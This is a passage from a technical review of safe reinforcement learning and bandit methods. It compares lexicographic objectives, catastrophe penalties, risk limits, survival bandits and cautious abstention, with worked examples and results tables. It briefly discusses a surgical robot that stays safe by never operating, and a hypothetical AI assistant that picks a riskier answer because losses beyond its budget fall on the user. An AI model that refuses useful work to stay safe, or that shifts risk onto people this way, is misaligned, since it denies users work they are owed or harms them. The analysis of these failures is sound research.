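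The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because it keeps a weight for every candidate. For thresholds, 410,000 weights are manageable. With a VC dimension of 10, the same formula allows $410{,}000^{10}$ candidates, or about $10^{56}$. There are ways to avoid listing all the candidates, but neither paper works them out for this problem or includes a large-scale test. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

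### Bayesian learners that ask for help

Some earlier researchers let a Bayesian agent decide when to ask by updating its probabilities for the possible environments. Plaut and colleagues point out that the true environment, or something close to it, must be among those possibilities, and the agent must be able to compute the updates. A short list of possible environments makes the updates easy to compute but is unlikely to include the real world.

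Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent of this kind in a 2020 paper on pessimism about unknown unknowns. Plaut and colleagues group it with work that focuses on safety. Any guarantees about reward in that work use the lenient comparison, which an agent in Hell can pass.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is closer to the sequel because it bounds regret on reward in MDPs with traps. According to Plaut and colleagues, it assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The bound is therefore of little use for a robot that never sees exactly the same situation twice. But with finitely many states the agent needs no measure of similarity, so the paper doesn't have to assume local generalization, and its bound doesn't worsen steeply with extra dimensions.

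Kosoy's agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's reward eventually approaches the best possible. The learner in the sequel has no such guarantee, because it only tries to predict what the mentor would do. For example, if the surgeon's technique is safe but slow, the robot will learn to be slow too.

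## Combining survival with reward

The main objection to maximizing survival alone is that doing nothing can be optimal. A surgical robot, for example, can avoid killing patients by never operating. If idling has a payoff of 1 in every round, always idling gives a survival probability of 1, so the robot has no reason to operate, however many patients need surgery. Measuring multiplicative regret doesn't reveal the problem, because an idle learner is at least as safe as any mentor and so has zero or negative regret.

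Idling isn't always safe. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane may well cause a crash, so the survival objective gives it a reason to keep moving, but only until it reaches a parking space.

Suppose the managers of a chemical plant can run it in one of three ways for a year:

| Speed | Profit | Risk of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | $90 million | 0.0001 |
| Fast | $100 million | 0.003 |

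Maximizing survival means shutting the plant. To reach any other answer, the objective has to include the profit in some way.

### Survival first, reward second

The most cautious way is to use reward only to break ties. Let S(π) be the survival probability of a policy π, and R(π) its average reward in runs without a catastrophe. Then π ranks above π′ if

$$S(\pi) > S(\pi'), \quad\text{or}\quad S(\pi) = S(\pi') \text{ and } R(\pi) > R(\pi').$$

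This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries work the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, show how to find the best policy in this order for an endless run. They start from the highest achievable chance of staying safe from each state, which a computer can calculate if it knows the MDP, and then take three steps:

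1. Delete every action that lowers this chance. They prove that the policies using only the remaining actions are exactly the ones with maximal survival.
2. Replace each transition probability with its value given that the run stays safe forever. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a 0.9 chance of staying safe and a state with a 0.6 chance. Among safe runs, the two states follow in 60% and 40% of cases.
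3. Find the policy with the highest average reward in this smaller MDP, using standard software.

The whole procedure takes polynomial time.

The experiments use a related pair of goals, first to maximize the probability of reaching a target and then to reach it in as few steps as possible. A robot crosses a slippery grid to reach a gem without falling into a hole. On one grid, Storm, a program for analyzing MDPs, found a policy that had the highest possible chance of success but took an average of 345 steps when it succeeded. The lexicographic method found a policy that was equally likely to succeed and took 34. On 100 random grids, Storm's policy took at least twice as long in nine cases out of ten, and at least a thousand times as long on 23 of the grids. A program that maximizes only a probability can therefore miss a lot of reward that it could have collected without lowering that probability.

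But the method never trades any safety for reward. In the 34-step example, the shortest path to the gem has only 10 steps. At one point the robot repeatedly aims away from a hole until it slips in the direction it needs to go, because heading there directly would carry a small risk of falling in. The lexicographic order would also require an inspection that lowered the chance of an explosion from $10^{-12}$ to $0.9 \times 10^{-12}$, even if it halved the plant's output. Shutting down is perfectly safe, so the order still favors it unless some useful policy is exactly as safe, and only in that case does the order answer the inaction objection.

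Exact ties are also rare when the risks are estimated from data. But over an infinite horizon, every policy may eventually lead to a catastrophe. All policies then tie at a survival probability of zero, and the first criterion no longer penalizes risk. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues rule this out by assuming a positive chance of staying safe. A finite horizon would also avoid it.

### A price on catastrophe

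A designer who is willing to accept some risk can subtract a penalty C for catastrophe and maximize

$$E[\text{reward}] - C \times \Pr(\text{catastrophe}).$$

An extra risk q is then worth taking whenever the extra reward exceeds q times the penalty C. At the plant, running fast instead of slowly earns another $10 million and adds a risk of 0.0029, so it is worthwhile if C is below about $3.4 billion. Running slowly is better than shutting down if C is below $900 billion, so it is the best option when C is between these two values.

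With a fixed list of policies, a large enough C gives the same ranking as the lexicographic order. But no single C works for every problem, because a reward gain of g outweighs any added risk smaller than g/C.

The penalty has to keep up with the length of the run as well. Suppose each task earns 1 and carries a risk r, and the run ends at the first catastrophe. The value of attempting n tasks is

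$$\bigl(1-(1-r)^n\bigr)\left(\frac{1-r}{r} - C\right).$$

The first factor is the chance of a catastrophe and is always positive, so n doesn't affect whether the tasks are worthwhile. The tasks are worthwhile when C = 20,000 and r = 0.00004, because the agent completes about 25,000 tasks on average before a catastrophe, which is more than C. It will therefore attempt a million tasks if it can, although its chance of surviving them all is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

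If the agent can keep earning reward after a catastrophe but is penalized only for the first one, it may refuse a single task but accept many. With C = 20,000 and a risk of 0.0001 per task, a single task earns 1 and carries an expected penalty of 2. But 20,000 tasks earn 20,000 and carry an expected penalty of about 17,300, because catastrophes after the first add no penalty.

If idling is safe and earns nothing, and a policy can earn at most T over T rounds, then the best policy's chance of catastrophe is at most T/C. Setting C = 100T therefore guarantees a chance of at most 1%. For this bound to go to zero as T grows, C must grow faster than T.

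Large penalties also make learning slow. For a standard bandit method, the number of training trials needed to guarantee good performance grows with the square of the penalty. An early proposal by AI safety researchers tried to avoid this by letting the learner train on simulated situations that it suspected were dangerous. Because these situations come up more often during training than in real use, the proposal could cap the penalty without changing which policies were good enough. It worked only if the learner's guess gave enough weight to every truly dangerous situation and simulated catastrophes did no real harm.

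### A limit on risk

Choosing C means deciding how much reward would offset a catastrophe, which many people would rather not do. They can instead set a limit δ and maximize reward among the policies whose chance of catastrophe is at most δ. With a limit of 0.001, the plant would run slowly.

Research on constrained MDPs often limits the expected number of violations instead. This is stricter. If N is the number of violations in a run, then

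$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le E[N],$$

so an expected number of at most δ guarantees a chance of at most δ that any violation happens. The reverse is false. Suppose a software fault affects 0.5% of runs and causes 200 violations in each of them. The chance of any violation is 0.005, which satisfies a limit of 0.01, but the expected number is 1, a hundred times the limit. If the first catastrophe ends the run, the two constraints are the same.

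Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, point out that if the risks are known, maximizing reward minus a penalty is equivalent to maximizing reward under some limit on risk. Converting a limit into a penalty may require allowing random choices. Suppose three plans have risks of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and rewards of 0, 1 and 10. With a limit of 0.01, the middle plan is the best single plan, but no penalty C would lead to choosing it, because it beats the safe plan only if C is below 100 and the risky plan only if C is above 900. A coin toss between the safe and risky plans also has a risk of 0.01 but earns 5 on average, so a designer who allows random choices would prefer it to the middle plan.

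Unlike a penalty, a limit gives no reason to reduce risk that is already below it. If one plan earns 100 with a risk of 0.0099 and another earns 99.9 with a risk of 0.0001, the first ranks higher under a limit of 0.01, even though it is 99 times as dangerous. The second would rank higher under a penalty above about 10.

A learner that has to discover the constraint needs a safe fallback. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut observe that methods with such a fallback generally also assume that the size of any violation is bounded and that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known margin. Suppose the fallback stays 0.1 below the limit and an untested action exceeds it by at most 1. The learner can then try an untested action with 9% probability in each round and still satisfy the constraint in expectation. That is reasonable for a limit on fuel consumption, but not for a limit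 that is fatal to exceed even once.

The limit may also be impossible to meet. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a rescue robot underground with 14% of its battery left and signs of either a methane leak or a fire. It can use 6% to find out which, or 6% to open ventilation doors, which would let it leave by the main shaft in either case. It can't do both. The paper's planner maximizes the chance of success among plans whose chance of failure is at most δ under every fault that is still plausible. If there is no such plan, the planner puts safety first by using a fallback that would be acceptable under all of those faults or, failing that, the plan with the lowest worst-case risk.

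### Survival bandits

In some problems a catastrophe is harmful mainly because it ends the run. A bankrupt trader, for example, can't trade any more. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study this case in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, using a bandit problem in which the learner starts with a budget B. In each round the learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, and adds its reward, which may be negative, to the budget. If the budget falls to zero, the learner is ruined and the run stops. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward up to ruin or round T, whichever comes first.

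They focus on rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and on budgets that are small compared with T. For any sensible policy, the goal is then approximately

$$\Pr(\text{no ruin}) \times E[\text{total reward if ruin were impossible}].$$

The objective multiplies the chance of survival by the reward. A policy that would earn 10% more is worth choosing if it lowers the chance of survival by less than about 9% in relative terms, for instance from 0.90 to 0.83. The implicit penalty for ruin is the reward the learner could have earned in the remaining rounds.

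No policy has sublinear regret in this problem for every set of arms. If the budget is 1, and one arm always pays 1 while another always pays −1, a learner that doesn't know which is which faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem on its first choice. Riou and colleagues therefore look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well for every set of arms and better for some.

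#### The lowest achievable risk of ruin

If a learner always plays an arm that pays 1 with probability $p_+$ and −1 with probability $p_-$, its chance of eventual ruin from a budget b is the classic gambler's ruin formula, $(p_-/p_+)^b$, or 1 if the arm loses on average or breaks even. Now divide the budget among the arms in shares $B_1, \ldots, B_K$, and stop playing an arm once it has lost its share. Ruin happens only if every arm loses its share, so the probability of ruin is

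$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \min\left(1, \left(\frac{p_-(k)}{p_+(k)}\right)^{B_k}\right).$$

The order in which the learner plays the arms makes no difference. Riou and colleagues prove that this is a lower bound in the Pareto sense, meaning that a policy with a lower risk of ruin for some arms must have a higher risk for others.

Dividing the budget keeps ruin unlikely, but it can lower the reward, because a good arm that has bad luck early is dropped forever. Their final algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, starts with equal shares and uses UCB to choose among the arms that still have some of their share left. Whenever the budget reaches another multiple of $nB^2$, the algorithm redivides the larger budget among all the arms, including those it had dropped. They prove that the algorithm is Pareto-optimal when the parameter n is set to log T.

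In other words, the algorithm survives first and then earns. Their main experiment shows why this is sensible. It has three arms:

| Arm | Chance of −1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of +1 | Average reward | Chance of ruin if played alone from a budget of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 100% |

Someone who knew these numbers and always played arm 1 would earn about 1,730 on average over 20,000 rounds. If they instead played arm 2 until the budget reached 50 and then switched to arm 1, they would earn about 1,955 and be ruined only 0.2% of the time. The safe phase takes roughly 800 rounds and gives up about 40 in reward, much less than it saves by preventing ruin.

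The learners in the experiment didn't know the numbers. Riou and colleagues ran each algorithm 200 times:

| Algorithm | Runs that ended in ruin | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 10% | 18,012 |
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 14,030 |
| Fixed shares with UCB | 5.5% | 18,907 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 10 | 4.5% | 19,106 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 1 | 8% | 18,408 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 100 | 7.5% | 18,508 |

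Thompson sampling, another standard bandit algorithm, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best. With three shares of 3, the formula gives a 6.4% chance of ruin for fixed shares, and dividing the budget afresh adds negligible risk for all three values of n, so the differences in ruin among the last four rows are probably due to chance. The algorithm with n = 10 had clearly the lowest regret. Fixed shares had about as much regret as Thompson sampling, despite far fewer ruins. Arm 1 has about an even chance of losing its share of 3 at some point, and a learner with fixed shares can't return to it afterwards.

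#### Adding a penalty for ruin

Veroutis and Godin give ruin an explicit price as well. Their agent maximizes the expected change in its budget minus λ times the probability of ruin. To value an arm, it simulates 100 possible futures by repeatedly drawing from the rewards it has already seen from that arm, and it adds a UCB bonus for arms it has rarely tried. (Drawing repeatedly from observed data is called bootstrapping.)

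They tested this with eight arms, 500 rounds, an initial budget of 0.5 and 1,000 runs per setting. Rewards were normally distributed, with each arm's average drawn from the range −0.01 to 0.01.

| Policy | Runs without ruin | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

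Up to λ = 100, a higher penalty improved both survival and the average budget, because a ruined agent stops earning. Above that, Veroutis and Godin see a trade-off between the two, but a difference of one percentage point in survival could be due to chance.

Even with λ = 1,000, a quarter of the runs ended in ruin. That penalty is 200 times what the best possible arm would earn on average in 500 rounds, so the objective strongly favored avoiding ruin. But whatever the penalty, the agent had to try the arms to learn which were safe, and trying each of the eight once would typically change its budget by about 0.4, nearly all it had.

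#### Losses larger than the budget

A survival bandit ignores any loss beyond the remaining budget. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues call this limited liability in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025). In their example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give, and the user's remaining patience is worth 10 points. The answer will leave the user satisfied (10 points), neutral (1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100).

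| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The very detailed answer looks best to the assistant because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10, and the user bears the rest of the loss. With many rounds left, the prospect of future reward would make the assistant more careful, but near the end of a run it has little future reward to lose. A trading program with the same incentives might gamble its firm's last million on a trade that could leave the owners a billion in debt.

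Multiplying survival chances doesn't solve this problem, since a survival probability also doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe is. The very detailed answer is more likely than the moderate one to keep the user. A designer who cares about the size of the loss has to include it in the objective.

### When one loss can be arbitrarily large

Liaw and Plaut account for the size of the loss by summing rewards as usual but removing the lower limit on them. A catastrophe then can't be averaged away, because a single loss of T lowers the average over T rounds by 1.

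Their learner can either abstain or commit, which means following an existing policy. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing in a situation x, described by n numbers, earns r(x), which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The existing policy works well in familiar situations, which lie near the origin, so r(0) is positive. Farther away it may fail badly, but r changes by at most L per unit of distance. The learner observes a noisy version of its reward after committing and learns nothing from abstaining.

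The learner's regret is the sum over all rounds of the larger of 0 and r(x), minus the learner's total reward. This answers the inaction objection because a learner that always abstains misses every reward near the origin, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

The first theorem shows that the learner also needs to be cautious. Suppose the average distance of situations from the origin is infinite, as it is for distributions with very heavy tails. Then with the reward function $r(x) = 1 - L|x|$, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. This is because committing at $x$ yields at least $L|x| - 1$ less reward than abstaining, and the average of this difference is infinite. Most bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they fail immediately. Waiting a fixed number of rounds first, or committing only with some fixed probability, doesn't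 help.

The second theorem is the impossibility result mentioned earlier, for situations that are all far from familiar ones. Its proof puts every situation at distance T from the origin, where committing either always earns 1 or always earns 1 − LT, with equal probability. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, a learner that ever commits has a 50% chance of losing 9,999 in one round. A learner that never commits has a 50% chance of missing 10,000. Its expected regret is about 5,000 either way. (The published proof multiplies by the smaller of the probabilities of committing and not committing, which could be zero. But a weighted average of the two regrets is at least the smaller one, so the theorem holds.)

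#### The trusted region

Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin, called the trusted region, and divide it into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. Abstain in every situation outside the trusted region.
3. Inside it, commit, and keep track of the average reward in each cube.
4. Once the data show that committing is harmful throughout a cube, abstain there permanently.

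The radius limits how much the learner can lose at once. For 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13, so with L = 1 no single loss exceeds about 13. Within the region, the learner is as optimistic as UCB and commits until it has evidence against doing so.

The bound on expected regret has two parts. The reward missed outside the region is at most T times the share of situations that lie beyond it. The cost of learning inside the region is at most of order

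$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\;T^{\,1-1/(n+2)},$$

where σ measures the noise. Both grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of situations, but sometimes only slightly. In one dimension, the factor $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$ doesn't fall below T until about 24 million rounds, even ignoring constants. In ten dimensions the exponent is 11/12.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations in one dimension with up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs per setting. They drew situations from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a version of UCB for problems in which similar situations have similar rewards.

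UCB did well in three of the four combinations. Caution is unnecessary when committing is always good, and extreme situations are too rare to matter when situations are normally distributed. But with Cauchy-distributed situations and a reward of 1 − |x|, UCB's regret was enormous, while the cautious algorithm still learned where to commit. In 500,000 draws from the Cauchy distribution, the most extreme situation is typically more than 400,000 from the origin. Committing there once would lose about three times the 140,000 or so that the best possible policy earns in the whole run.

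The cautious algorithm tolerates many smaller losses, though. In the same setting, committing is harmful in about 1,900 of the cubes in the trusted region, and the learner has to commit at least once in each one it visits to find this out. Those first tries alone would add up to a loss of more than 11,000 units. The algorithm accepts this loss in exchange for later gains, which is reasonable if a unit is a dollar but means accepting thousands of deaths if a unit is a death.

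Whether a loss is irreparable also depends on the horizon. A loss of one million is ten times what a learner could earn in 100,000 rounds, but over a billion rounds it lowers the average reward per round by only 0.001. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable at every horizon and suggest traps in an MDP as an alternative.

### What each approach needs and what it tolerates

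| Approach | What the designer or learner must know | Irreversible losses it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Survival first, reward second | Every transition probability | Only those that no policy can make less likely |
| Penalty C | The price of a catastrophe, and the risks | Any catastrophe whose added risk q brings a reward above qC |
| Limit δ | The acceptable risk, and either the risks or a safe fallback with room to spare | Any, as long as the total chance stays below δ |
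| Survival bandit | The budget, and the horizon for the strongest guarantee | Ruin, if the expected reward is high enough, and all losses beyond the budget |
| Abstaining with unbounded losses | A safe way to do nothing, which situations are familiar, L, the noise level and the horizon | Repeated losses of up to about L ln T each |

The first three approaches define a goal but not how to learn the risks. The last two include a way to learn, but they depend on warnings. A survival bandit's budget shrinks before it reaches zero, and an abstaining learner gets poor rewards in one cube before it meets anything worse. If the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, neither can learn in time, so the information has to come from elsewhere, such as a mentor. In an MDP with traps, a mentor's help can also let a learner earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.
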